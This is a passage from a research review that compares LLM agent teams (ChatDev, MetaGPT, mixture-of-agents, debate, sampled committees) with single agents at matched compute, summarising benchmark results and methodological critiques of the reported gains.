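| Qwen-Max | 43.3 | 49.6 | 43.9 | 1.7 |
| Qwen-70B | 35.8 | 42.1 | 43.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-7B | 22.4 | 24.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 |

ChatDev did worse than a single call with four of the six models, and it cost 10 to 25 times as much. The two scored about the same with Qwen-Max. ChatDev did clearly better only with Qwen-70B, where it gained more than seven points, although GPT-Engineer got most of that gain with one agent.

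The weakest model, Qwen-7B, had the largest drop, meeting half as many requirements with ChatDev as with a single call. This is possibly because smaller models often break the message formats that teams depend on, a problem that *MASLab* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports in another framework. Liu and colleagues blame the way information moves between phases. Later roles lose track of important details if they see too much of the earlier work, but if they see too little, the design barely influences the code.

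MetaGPT's near-zero scores are probably weak evidence about teamwork, because they stay near zero even with Claude Haiku 4.5. Hong and colleagues had warned that MetaGPT could not fully handle user interfaces, and every task here was a web page. MetaGPT also did poorly in *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), which tested it with GPT-4o on a different kind of task, building AI software. It was the cheapest of three systems, at $1.19 per task, but the code it saved averaged only 11 lines, compared with 273 for GPT-Pilot.

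*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper, estimates that specialized small models could reliably handle about 60 percent of MetaGPT's model calls. The estimate is a judgment based on what the roles do, and no test runs support it. Even if it is right, a larger model would have to handle the rest.

### What the evidence says about weak models

The original papers make a fair case that structured handovers can help a capable model write a small program. A written design gives the engineer something to follow, and running the code catches mistakes that reading it misses. This supports the modest claim that teams make fewer slips on steps their members can already do. Neither framework writes several complete programs and picks the best, so the results are not evidence about whether teams choose well among attempts.

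The papers provide much less evidence about whether weak models can become competent together. GPT-4 was the strongest model available in 2023. GPT-3.5 was weaker but still had the minimum competence these tasks required, since ChatDev's first draft already ran 77 percent of the time. The programs were also short, averaging about 250 lines for MetaGPT and 144 for ChatDev. Qian and colleagues considered the technology better suited to prototypes than to complex real applications. They found that the agents wrote simple logic and sometimes filled an information system with fixed sample data instead of connecting it to a database.

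The single agents in these comparisons often had only one attempt at the task, while the teams could review, run and repair their code. A fair comparison would let the single agents do this too.

### Folding the roles into one agent

Two papers from January 2026 built such an opponent. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) notes that most teams consist of copies of one model with different prompts, so a single agent can play all the roles in turn within one conversation. The paper proves that if the model receives the same role prompt and history at each step, the single agent produces the same distribution of results as the team. The proof assumes that the tools behave predictably, that the next role depends only on the visible history, and that both systems share any randomness in how the model picks its words.

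The single agent is usually cheaper to run because the computer can store and reuse its calculations for text the model has already read, while separate agents process much of that text again. In tests on coding, maths, question answering and planning, mostly with GPT-4o-mini, one agent performed as well as the teams at lower cost.

Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, turned each role in a team into a skill, a short description plus instructions. One agent then worked through all the skills in a single call. On grade-school maths problems, a team of a decomposer, a solver and a verifier scored 94 percent, and the single agent scored 92. On questions that require combining several facts, the team scored 84 percent and the single agent 88. Both scored 100 percent on HumanEval, but Li checked only whether the code was valid Python, not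 whether it solved the problem. Across the three benchmarks, the single agent used 54 percent fewer tokens and took half the time.

Li also explains that a team can be folded in this way only if its members use the same model, work in an order that one agent can follow, and base their answers only on a shared history. This excludes teams whose members debate as opponents, produce independent samples, have private information, or use different models.

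Picking the right skill becomes harder as the list grows. The accuracy of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed above 90 percent up to about 20 skills and declined steadily beyond 30. Accuracy halves at 84 skills for GPT-4o and 92 for GPT-4o-mini, according to Li's fitted curve. At 200 skills, the models chose correctly about 20 percent of the time.

Similar skills cause many of the errors. With 20 clearly different skills, the models made no mistakes, but when half of the 20 were near-duplicates of the others, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 points. Sorting the skills into groups and having the model choose a group first improved accuracy, which for GPT-4o-mini rose from about 45 percent to about 84 percent on large libraries. Li used artificial skill libraries and measured only the choice of skill, so the exact thresholds may not hold in real work.

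MetaGPT and ChatDev have about five roles each, far fewer than the number at which this breaks down. These two papers didn't fold either framework, but both frameworks seem good candidates because they run copies of one model in a mostly fixed order. ChatDev is an imperfect fit because its later phases don't see the earlier conversations.

If a single agent can reproduce a team's work, the team's results show that the model works better in a good scaffold, not that the team has an ability its members lack. This is less certain for projects too large for one conversation. Li noticed that folding helped less as the output approached the model's context limit, which the short benchmark tasks in these experiments rarely tested. Separate agents with their own contexts may still have an advantage on very large programs.

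### ChatDev's learned orchestrator

Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly uses MetaGPT and ChatDev as baselines and to study how teams of agents fail. Some of ChatDev's builders have since moved away from fixed roles in a fixed order. In *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration*, Dang, Qian and colleagues (2025) note that fifty agents exchanging messages in a mesh can take up to ten hours to write a program of a few hundred lines.

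Their alternative, called Puppeteer and available in ChatDev's code repository, trains an orchestrator to decide which agent should act next. One agent breaks down the problem, another criticises, another summarises, and some use tools such as web search or a code interpreter. After each task, the orchestrator receives a reward for a good result and a penalty for the computation it used. Reinforcement learning then makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely.

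Dang and colleagues tested a team whose members all ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. On four benchmarks, the model averaged 0.42 out of 1 alone, 0.51 as a team with an untrained orchestrator, and 0.61 as a team with a trained one. On ChatDev's own software requests, the scores were 0.46, 0.70 and 0.72, so most of the improvement there came before any training.

The most striking gain was on maths problems with very large numbers, where the model alone scored zero and the trained team scored 48 percent. But a single agent that used the same model and repeatedly criticised and revised its own answers scored 47.5 percent, so the gain is weak evidence that a team can do what a single agent can't. The team also had help from a larger model, since its orchestrator was initially a version of Llama-3.1 with 70 billion parameters, almost nine times as many as each member. Runs were limited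 to four steps by default, so they provide little evidence about long-horizon tasks.

Training also improved Puppeteer's mixed team of large models, from 0.69 to 0.77. Over the course of training, the orchestrator called on fewer of these models before stopping, and in one example a single agent reasoning alone replaced an exchange between two agents. With small models, the number of agents stayed about the same, and the orchestrator saved tokens mainly by choosing agents that used fewer of them.

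## Pooling answers: mixture-of-agents and sampled committees

MetaGPT and ChatDev divide a job among their members. A simpler way to use several models is to give each the whole question and combine their answers.

### How mixture-of-agents works

The best-known design of this kind is mixture-of-agents, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*. It arranges models in layers. In the first layer, six open models answer the user's question separately. In the second, the same six models each receive the question and all six answers, with instructions to write one better reply and a warning that some of the answers may be biased or wrong. In the third, a single model, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, reads the six new replies and writes the final one. One question therefore takes 13 model calls, and the user sees no output until the last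 call begins.

Proposers are models that write answers for other models to read, and aggregators are models that merge those answers. Wang and colleagues found that a model wrote better replies after reading other models' answers, even when those answers were worse than what it could write alone. Some models were much better in one role than the other. WizardLM was the best proposer of the six models but a mediocre aggregator.

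A merged reply can be better than any of the replies it combines. In one example, a user asks how to become an author. GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the merged reply a preference score of 0.33 out of 1 and none of the six proposals more than 0.16. The aggregator had collected useful tips from several of the proposals. Advice is unusually easy to merge, though, and combining two partly correct patches to a program doesn't usually produce a correct one.

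### What the AlpacaEval score measures

The mixture scored 65.1 percent on the AlpacaEval 2.0 test. GPT-4o, the previous leader, scored 57.5, and WizardLM, the best of the six members, scored 51.3. A cheaper version with two layers reached 59.3 percent at about the cost of GPT-4o.

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions of the kind people give to chatbots. A judge based on GPT-4 compares each reply with one from an earlier version of GPT-4, and the score is roughly the share of comparisons that the tested system wins. The score includes a correction for length, because such judges tend to favor long answers. The correction matters a lot here, since without it WizardLM alone scored 62.3 percent and the mixture 59.8.

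The test's rankings of models agree closely with human preferences, but nobody runs the code or checks the plan in a reply, so the test doesn't measure whether a task was completed. Scores can also differ widely from general ability. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists a tuned version of Gemma 2 with only 9 billion parameters at 76.7 percent, 19 points above GPT-4o. Its replies score well with the judge, but it is very unlikely to be more capable than GPT-4o.

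Wang and colleagues also tested the method on MATH, a set of competition problems with checkable answers. Mixtral, the weakest of the six models, scored 28.2 percent alone and 53.4 percent when given the others' answers. That was still just below WizardLM, the best of the six, which scored 54.4 percent alone. The best result in any layer was 58.4 percent, four points above WizardLM alone, and a third layer didn't improve on it. Most of the weaker models' gains therefore only brought them up to the level of the strongest model.

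### Repeated samples from one model

Li and colleagues asked whether using different models was necessary. Their variant, Self-MoA, samples all six proposals from the single best model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with the same aggregator and two layers, six samples from WizardLM scored 65.7 percent, compared with 59.1 percent for the six-model mixture.

In the original mixture-of-agents paper, Wang and colleagues reported 61.3 percent for six different proposers and 56.7 percent for six samples from one model, and they concluded that diversity helps. But the single model was apparently Qwen1.5-110B, a weaker proposer. In another table, they reported 63.8 percent with WizardLM as the only proposer, which is higher than the mixture's score.

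Li and colleagues then tested three small models, one specialised in general knowledge, one in code and one in maths. They tried 13 mixtures of six proposals on MMLU (general-knowledge questions), CRUX (predicting what short Python functions do) and MATH. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The general model wrote the final answer in both pooled conditions.

| Method | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
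|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, one answer | 66.2 | 49.5 | 69.6 |
| Best of the 13 mixtures | 68.9 | 47.0 | 67.6 |
| Self-MoA with the best model | 69.0 | 50.8 | 68.4 |

On code and maths, every mixture did worse than a single answer from the right specialist model. Even Self-MoA did slightly worse on maths, probably because a general model was merging answers from a model that was better at maths. When the maths model merged its own samples, it scored 69.8, about the same as a single answer.

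To find out why, Li and colleagues measured the proposers' average accuracy and the variety of their answers in about 70 combinations per test. Both helped, but accuracy mattered more on all three tests. On CRUX, a typical increase in accuracy helped three times as much as a typical increase in variety. Adding a different model usually increases variety but lowers average accuracy, so it often makes the combined result worse.

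Mixing did help in a few cases. When Li and colleagues combined the three tests into one and did not tell the system which test a question came from, two mixtures beat six samples from the best all-round model by less than half a point. In another experiment, they merged 30 samples from one model and then added a second model. Accuracy rose by about two points when the second model was equally strong and fell by more than 1.5 when it was five points weaker.

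Other researchers have found larger benefits from mixing models. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that mixed teams of four or more agents consistently beat the best single-model team on formal logic questions, by up to 14.3 points with eight agents. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that a varied group beats Self-MoA when its members are equally good. That condition is hard to meet in practice, because one of the available models is usually better than the rest.

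### Picking an answer or blending the answers

Part of the disagreement may come from how the proposals are combined. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, point out that both mixture-of-agents and Self-MoA blend the proposals into a new reply. Blending can lose the one outstanding answer in a varied set, which a judge that picks a single answer can keep.

They express this as a threshold. Suppose the best model's answers are worth 70 points on average, a mixed team's answers average 60, and the best answer in each of the team's sets averages 80. A random pick from the mixed team yields 60 and a perfect pick yields 80, so the judge has to capture half of that 20-point gap before the mixed team matches the best model. In general, the share it must capture is

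(best model − team average) / (team's best answer − team average)

Maryanskyy and colleagues tested this on 42 tasks in seven categories. When a judge picked the answer, a mixed team won 81 percent of comparisons with a single Claude Opus model, while a team of identical models won 51 percent, about what chance would give. The mixed team won about half of its comparisons when it chose an answer by majority vote, and 18 percent when it blended its answers.

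The size of these differences is doubtful, because the panel that scored the results was not fully independent of the judges that picked the answers. With independent judges, the findings pointed the same way, but the win rates shrank by 53 to 67 percent. Wang and colleagues had found the opposite in 2024, with blending clearly beating having the same aggregator model pick one of the proposals. Which method is better probably depends on how well the particular model judges and writes.

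Choosing a model before it answers seems even harder. Chen studied 15 models on a mix of standard tests. The best model scored 92.3 percent, and a perfect choice of model for each question would have scored 96.7. Three trained routers, programs that read a question and decide which model should answer it, did barely better than the best single model or did worse. When GPT-5 mini did the routing with a summary of each model's strengths, it sent every question to the model with the best overall score.

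Chen also measured how often every model fails at once. This rate limits the accuracy of any method that returns one of the members' answers. On 330 competition maths problems, all 67 models in a larger pool were wrong on 17, or 5.2 percent, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2 percent. Seventeen is a small number, but the excess suggests that nearly every model fails some questions for the same reason, and that pairwise correlations understate this. All models failed on 12.7 percent of graduate-level science questions without answer options.

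### SLM-MUX: small models that don't talk

The models in these mixtures were mostly large. *SLM-MUX* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) combines small models, with up to a few tens of billions of parameters, without any conversation between them. Each model answers the question several times, and its confidence is the share of its samples that give its most common answer. The system returns the answer of the model with the highest confidence. If two models tie, it uses the one that was more accurate on a set of practice questions.

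In one example, a man wants to save $1,125 in April and to save twice as much per day in the second half of the month as in the first. On the first try, three models give $750, $50 and $150 as the daily amount for the second half. After two more tries each, Gemma has produced $50 all three times, while each of the others has produced three different answers. The system returns $50, which is correct.

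They tested the method with Llama 3.1 8B, Mixtral 8×7B and Gemma 2 27B. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and GSM8K grade-school maths problems.

| Method | MATH | GPQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 56.8 | 38.9 | 84.2 |
| Best single model, self-consistency | 58.0 | 42.4 | 86.8 |
| Mixture-of-agents | 51.4 | 33.3 | 81.6 |
| Debate | 51.6 | 36.8 | 80.8 |
| Members check one another's answers | 48.4 | 35.3 | 86.4 |
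| SLM-MUX | 61.8 | 42.1 | 87.8 |

SLM-MUX beat discussion-based methods by up to 13.4 points. Its lead over voting among repeated answers from the best single model was much smaller, at 3.8 points on MATH and 1.0 on GSM8K, and it scored slightly lower on GPQA.

Choosing the members carefully helped more. Wang, Wan and colleagues searched for models that solve different questions, and penalized groups in which one model is consistently wrong where another is right. The best pair for MATH was Mistral Small 24B and Qwen2.5 7B, which scored 80.0 percent together, compared with 75.5 percent for the better of the two alone. On GPQA, accuracy peaked with two models and fell as more were added, even though the share of questions that at least one model could answer kept rising. Each new model adds some correct answers and some confident wrong ones, which can't be separated using the confidence score.

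The paper claims that two small models together can beat Qwen2.5 72B, which is about three times the size of the larger member of the pair. With up to nine samples from each model, the best pairs scored 93.7 percent on GSM8K, compared with 90.4 for the large model, and 49.9 percent on GPQA, compared with 44.9. On MATH they came within half a point of the large model. However, the better member of the GPQA pair scored 45.1 percent alone, about the same as the large model.

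### Why discussion hurt the small models

With a group of large models (DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o), the same three discussion methods generally beat the best member, by up to 2 points. With the small models, all three fell short of the best member on MATH and GPQA, by up to 8.4 points. Wang, Wan and colleagues blame groupthink for the shortfall. The small models' debates ended in a wrong answer on 242 of 500 problems. A language model that read the transcripts attributed 144 of these failures (59.5 percent) to members conforming to a mistaken majority or giving up a correct view.

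This is suggestive, but the instructions for the first analysis of each transcript included a question about groupthink, which may have inflated the count. Conformity also doesn't show that the debate caused the failures, since a group that was unanimously wrong at the start would have failed without it.

Another, simpler explanation for part of the difference is that the small models were much less evenly matched than the large ones. On MATH, Gemma scored 56.8 percent alone and Mixtral 31.6, a gap of 25 points, while the best and worst large models were 11 points apart. On GPQA, which has four options per question, Llama scored 23.7 percent, no better than guessing. Li and colleagues' results suggest that members this weak would lower a mixture's performance whether or not they gave in to one another.

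Newer small models seem to be better at debate. Zhao and colleagues found that debate among copies of Qwen2.5-3B gained little over a vote, while debate among copies of Qwen3-4B, a slightly larger model from the next generation, gained in every round. They also showed models another agent's reasoning with all stated answers removed. Correct reasoning moved Qwen3-4B and OLMo3-7B further towards the right answer than wrong reasoning of the same length, so these models were responding to the argument and not just to how many agents agreed. The benefit was still uneven. On one set of maths problems, a debate among four copies of OLMo3-7B scored 85.3 percent, while a plain vote of twenty samples scored 88.3 percent.

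### The GPT-5.4 nano committee

The most informative experiment on pooling tests a single small model on realistic work. Sunkaraneni and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 nano on the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. For each bug, an agent reads the bug report, explores the code and writes a patch, which counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests. With one run per bug, the agent fixed 67.0 percent of them.

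Sunkaraneni and colleagues then ran the model independently eight times on each fault and had it choose among the resulting patches without seeing the hidden tests. In the first stage, five critic calls judge whether each patch would fix the fault without breaking anything else. A patch with no votes in favor drops out. In the second stage, the model compares the remaining patches in pairs. It must diagnose the fault, list what each patch changes, and choose the patch more likely to pass the tests. It sees each pair in both orders, and a win counts only if the same patch wins both times, because language models are often biased toward the option that comes first. The patch with the most wins is the committee's answer.

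The committee fixed 76.4 percent of the faults. A perfect selector would have fixed 79.0 percent, the share for which at least one of the eight patches was correct. Picking a patch at random fixed 68.4 percent, picking the shortest fixed 69.4 percent, and picking the one most similar to the others fixed 70.0 percent. Pairwise comparison without critics fixed 75.8 percent. When a patch needed all five votes to stay in, the committee's result fell to 76.0 percent because the critics began to reject good patches.

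The eight runs cost about $0.90 per fault, or 11 cents each. One comparison per pair raised the total to $0.97 and the success rate to 75.5 percent, and three comparisons raised them to $1.10 and 76.2 percent. Spending $1.85 on fifteen comparisons per pair gave no further gain. Sunkaraneni and colleagues cite a published result for Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, which also fixed 76.4 percent, at $1.05 per fault. The two systems ran under different conditions, so the prices are only roughly comparable, but the committee seems to have matched Opus without saving money.

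Repeating the experiment with three open models gave mixed results. A simpler committee that used only comparisons raised the score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 53.8 to 67.1 percent and that of Qwen3.6-27B from 66.4 to 72.3 percent. With Gemma 4 31B it reached 61.0 percent, better than a random pick but worse than always taking the shortest patch.

The judge chose better when it could also look at the code around the patches. In a separate run with the 27B Qwen model, the judge chose from the same patches with and without access to that code. The committee fixed 69.6 percent of the faults with access and 67.0 percent without it.

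### Maths, proofs and other tests

Sunkaraneni and colleagues ran similar committees on other kinds of problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, and coverage is again the percentage with at least one correct attempt.

| Test | Model | Attempts | One attempt | Committee | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, two hardest levels | Qwen2.5-3B | 8 | 48.8 | 71.2 | 75.0 |
| GSM-Plus (altered school maths) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 49.1 | 75.5 | 83.6 |
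| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 5 | 70.2 | 75.2 | 81.0 |
| miniF2F-hard (formal proofs) | Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 5 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 32.3 |

The two maths results look the most impressive, and they are far better than a majority vote, which scored 58.6 and 66.9 percent. However, some of the gain may have come from the judge solving the problems itself. The judge, Qwen3-1.7B, was from a newer generation than the models that wrote the answers, and it used 98 percent of all the tokens, compared with about 3 percent for judging in the software experiment.

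On formal proofs, the committee solved 41 of 164 problems instead of 32, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.064). The proofs were written for Lean, a program that checks proofs automatically, but the judge wasn't allowed to use Lean's results, a restriction that a real user wouldn't face. Running Lean on all five attempts at each problem would have found a correct proof for 53 problems.

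In several cases a simple automated check made the judging unnecessary. On Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a given order, the first attempt succeeded 59.5 percent of the time and the committee 99.0 percent. Using a short program to test whether a plan works also achieved 99.0 percent, with about a sixth of the tokens. On LiveCodeBench, running the example tests that come with each problem did as well as the committee.

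The judging can also lower the success rate. On CommonGen, a test of writing a sentence that includes every word on a list, the first attempt succeeded 80.5 percent of the time. The committee's choice succeeded 73.0 percent of the time and took 28 times as many tokens. Presumably the comparator chose sentences that read well over clumsier ones that contained every word. On two tests of everyday reasoning, committees used 11 to 12 times as many tokens and gained a point or less.

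### What the committee could not solve

The GPT-5.4 nano committee failed on 118 of the 500 faults. In 13 of these failures, it generated a correct patch but did not select it. In the other 105, or 89 percent, none of the eight patches was correct, so even a perfect judge would not have helped.

Doubling the attempts from eight to sixteen barely helped either, raising coverage from 79.0 to 79.2 percent, or one more fault. If the model had the same chance of fixing each of the 105 faults left after eight attempts, that chance would be roughly one in 840 per attempt. A thousand attempts would then have about a 70 percent chance of producing a correct patch for a given fault. They would cost about $110 per fault, and the judge would have to find one or two correct patches among a thousand. The true odds surely vary from fault to fault and may be zero for some.

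GPT-5.4 nano is therefore a weak model for about a fifth of this benchmark, and the committee fixed none of the faults in that fifth. All of the committee's improvement came from faults that the model fixes on some attempts but not others. Pooling made the model more reliable at work it could already do by choosing better among its attempts, which is the second of the three things a team might add. This brought a small model up to the level of a much larger one, but GPT-5.4 nano already met the competence floor for this work.

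None of the other committees started below the floor either. The committee for formal proofs came closest, with a model that solved about a fifth of the problems alone, and it also has the weakest evidence of a gain. Mixture-of-agents could in principle go further, since an aggregator may write a correct answer that no proposer had. For maths, Wang and colleagues report the accuracy of each layer but not the share of problems that at least one proposer had solved, so their results don't show how often this happened. Their maths results also don't include a comparison with a single model that uses the same number of tokens.

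## Teams against single agents at equal compute

Because a team makes many more model calls than one quick answer takes, the choice of baseline often decides which side wins.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compares single answers, majority votes and debates across 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark. On average, a single answer was right 67.0 percent of the time, a majority vote of five copies 74.7 percent, and a two-round debate among five copies 71.5 percent. The vote counted the answers the debaters gave before reading each other's. The debate used more compute than the vote and was about three points less accurate.

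Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, who compiled these averages, proposes a rule for such comparisons. Researchers can claim that a team helps only if it beats a baseline that used at least as many resources. A baseline that did as well with no more resources than the team is enough to rule out a benefit.

By this rule, a vote of five is too small a baseline for anyone who wants to credit a debate among five. Suppose K agents each write an answer in each of T rounds, and from the second round on they also read the answers the others have just written. The debate then uses as many tokens as

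KT + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

separate answers, where r is the share of a single call's tokens that the model writes itself, as opposed to the prompt it reads. With five agents, three rounds and r at one half, this comes to 35. A fair vote would therefore have 35 voters.

Results also depend on which resource researchers count. *Compositional Skill Execution in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim) compared a team of mid-priced models with a single expensive model on a three-stage task. The team needed no more rounds than the single model, but its token overhead was five times as large.

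### The 260 configurations of Kim and colleagues

The largest controlled comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. Kim and colleagues tested single agents and four team arrangements (independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid) on six benchmarks that require tools and several steps. They used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. They kept prompts and tools the same throughout. Most teams had three members, plus an orchestrator where the arrangement called for one. The table shows the average percentage of tasks completed.

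| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (company research) | 35 | 63 (centralized) | 55 (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32 | 35 (decentralized) | 21 (independent) |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 63 | 66 (decentralized) | 56 (independent) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 52 | 51 (hybrid) | 44 (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34 | 35 (independent) | 28 (centralized) |
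| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 57 | 35 (hybrid) | 17 (independent) |

The centralized team scored 80.8 percent higher than the single agent on the finance questions, and the independent team scored 70.0 percent lower than the single agent on PlanCraft. Across all benchmarks and arrangements, using a team lowered the score by an average of 0.3 percent.

The records of individual runs suggest why the two extremes differ. To make a stone wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralized team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory check to another and the crafting to a third, although every agent could see the inventory and the lookup was instant. A question about a merger, by contrast, can be split into separate searches. One agent can read the news, another can read the company's filings and a third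 can look into the effects on its operations. A single agent has to do these searches one after another and tends to search too narrowly.

Most of the finance gain did not depend on communication between agents. The independent team, whose members don't communicate, gained about 20 points, compared with 28 for the centralized team. Wider searching probably explains much of the improvement.

The budgets were also probably unequal. Kim and colleagues say they matched the maximum number of iterations and the average number of reasoning tokens. But single agents and centralized teams had almost the same overall success rate, at 46.6 and 46.3 percent, while single agents had about three times as many successes per token. The teams must therefore have used about three times as many tokens. The paper's appendix also gives single agents at most 10 iterations, and centralized teams up to five rounds,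 with three iterations per round for each of three members. The teams' losses are more convincing given this larger budget, but it could explain some of their gains.

The number of turns grows faster than the number of agents. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, and a hybrid team took 44.3. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to these averages, which predicts about 157 turns for ten agents. It would give roughly 2,300 for fifty, but that is far beyond the team sizes used in the fit. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

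### What the error figures measure

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams only 4.4 times, because an orchestrator can catch a member's mistake before it reaches the final answer. These figures are estimates, from the tokens in each run's record, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. Independent teams failed on only about 1.2 times as many tasks as single agents (63.0 percent against 53.4 percent).

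The independent arrangement was also unusually weak, since nothing compared the members' answers or took a vote. We can therefore infer little from its poor results about self-consistency or committees with a selector. The benefit of central checking is more believable for particular mistakes, such as losing track of an established fact, which happened in 15.8 to 25.2 percent of single-agent runs and 8.3 percent of runs with an orchestrator.

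To predict which arrangement will work, Kim and colleagues fitted a formula with 20 parameters, including the model's general ability, the number of tools, and several measures of coordination. It explains 37.3 percent of the variation in scores it was not fitted to, or 41.3 percent if ability is measured by the model's average score on these same benchmarks when working alone. A version with only ability, number of tools and number of agents still explains 36.0 percent.

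The full formula chose the best arrangement for 87 percent of the configurations held back from the fit. It did worse with newer models. On web research, it predicted that hybrid teams would do best for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, but another arrangement did better for all three.

### The 45 percent rule

The study's best-known result is that teams stop helping once a single agent completes about 45 percent of the tasks. This is the point where two terms in the formula cancel out. One adds a small benefit for using more agents, and the other reduces that benefit as the single agent's score rises.

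Both terms are uncertain. The bonus is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.49). The shrinking term has a p-value of 0.004 if all results are treated as independent, but results from the same benchmark are not, and the p-value rose to 0.105 when Kim and colleagues allowed for this. They call the fading of gains their most robust finding. However, the term that survives all their checks shows only that systems score higher where a single agent also scores higher. Yang and Shi (2026) point out in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* that the formula explains how well a system performs, not how much a team adds.

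More direct evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who compared a single agent with the best of their four team arrangements on 16 combinations of a model and a benchmark, either SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench. In 15 of them, the rule correctly predicted whether the team would do better. The three newer models' gains on web research also fit the rule. GPT-5.2 rose from 45 percent alone to 48 percent with its best team, while the two Gemini models rose from 34 and 36 percent to 48 and 50 percent.

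But each of the 16 pairings used only 20 tasks, and chance alone can produce this kind of pattern. Suppose a team and a single agent would each complete half of all tasks in the long run. If the single agent happens to complete 8 of 20, the team will probably appear about ten points better, and if it happens to complete 12, about ten points worse. The team's apparent advantage therefore shrinks as the single agent's score rises, even though the two are equally good. In simulations by Yang and Shi where gains really did fade, a repeat of the 16-pairing test was right about 74 percent of the time on average and reached 15 out of 16 in only 4 percent of runs.

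In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), Kim and colleagues describe the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". That seems right, because even an accurate threshold would only mark the single-agent score above which teams stop helping. It doesn't show how competent agents must be for a team to help, and a score below it doesn't guarantee a gain. Single agents averaged 34 percent on Terminal-Bench, well below the threshold, and centralized teams scored lower.

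The result closest to this report's question is a single row in the appendix. GPT-5 nano fixed 1 of 20 software faults alone and 5 to 7 of 20 in teams. Most of that gain could have come from extra attempts, because the team whose agents didn't communicate still fixed 5. Another small model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, fixed 3 faults alone, 5 or 6 in teams that communicated, and 8 in the team that didn't. With a limit of ten iterations, a single agent may also have run out of steps. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5 nano completed 25 percent of tasks alone and 20 to 30 percent in teams.

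### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's *PACE* checks how often published gains survive a stronger baseline, using 516 team configurations from nine studies. For 318 comparisons, the studies report both a single greedy pass, in which the model always writes its most likely next word, and a baseline that samples several answers. Teams beat the greedy pass in 123 of these comparisons, but in 53 of the 123 the advantage vanished or reversed against the sampled baseline. Many of those 53 advantages over the greedy pass were small, and by the audit's main estimate only 15 were clearly larger than chance.

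Teams were 4.2 percentage points less accurate on average than baselines that sampled repeatedly or had a matched budget, and they did no better than those baselines in 74 percent of comparisons. The choice of baseline can reverse the result. For example, a method that Ke and colleagues introduced scored 8.9 points above the baselines its developers chose, but 2.4 points below those in a later audit.

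The average is a poor estimate for teams in general. Six of the nine studies were designed as skeptical tests of teams, and one study supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. The audit includes only 18 comparisons from Kim and colleagues, all on software faults and command-line tasks, so it leaves out the large gains they found on finance. Results also vary so much across the nine studies that the audit's predicted range for a new study includes a positive effect.

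The gap is smaller in the studies that controlled resources directly, where teams were 1.2 points behind on average. In one of these, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require combining several facts. By the audit's count, teams were ahead in 32 of 96 comparisons and trailed by 0.7 points on average. Half of those comparisons involve one model repeatedly refining its own work, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi considers a single agent. Without them, teams were 0.2 points ahead, which is practically a tie. Yang and Shi report that the single agent was best or tied for best at every budget except the smallest.

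The audit also covers a study by Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) of teams designed by software. On average, those teams scored 0.7 points below a single greedy pass and 4.1 points below a vote of five. According to Yang and Shi, the teams mostly lost to the vote while costing up to ten times as much.

### Debate and split evidence in a small model

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran new experiments with Llama 3.1 8B. On 250 MMLU-Pro questions, five copies that debated for three rounds scored 56.7 percent and used about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote of 16 independent samples scored 58.1 percent with about 14,000 tokens. The difference is within the margin of error, but debate is unlikely to be better by more than about 3.5 points. A mixture-of-agents did clearly worse, scoring 7.2 points below voting at equal compute.

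A placebo test showed that the content of the debate mattered little. The agents received messages about a different question, cut or repeated to match the length of the real ones, and still scored 55.0 percent. Real debate also produced more unanimous wrong answers, on 16.4 percent of questions compared with 2.4 percent for five independent samples.

In another test, five agents with different evidence had to choose among four candidates. All of them saw the same four facts favoring a wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six facts favoring the right one. Together, they had enough information to choose correctly. The table shows how often each method did so on 200 such problems.

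| Method | Correct (percent) | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of five agents with partial evidence | 7.7 | 3,965 |
| Vote of thirty samples with partial evidence | 1.0 | 23,002 |
| Debate with partial evidence | 18.2 | 23,604 |
| Debate with irrelevant messages | 24.8 | 34,819 |
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5 | 777 |

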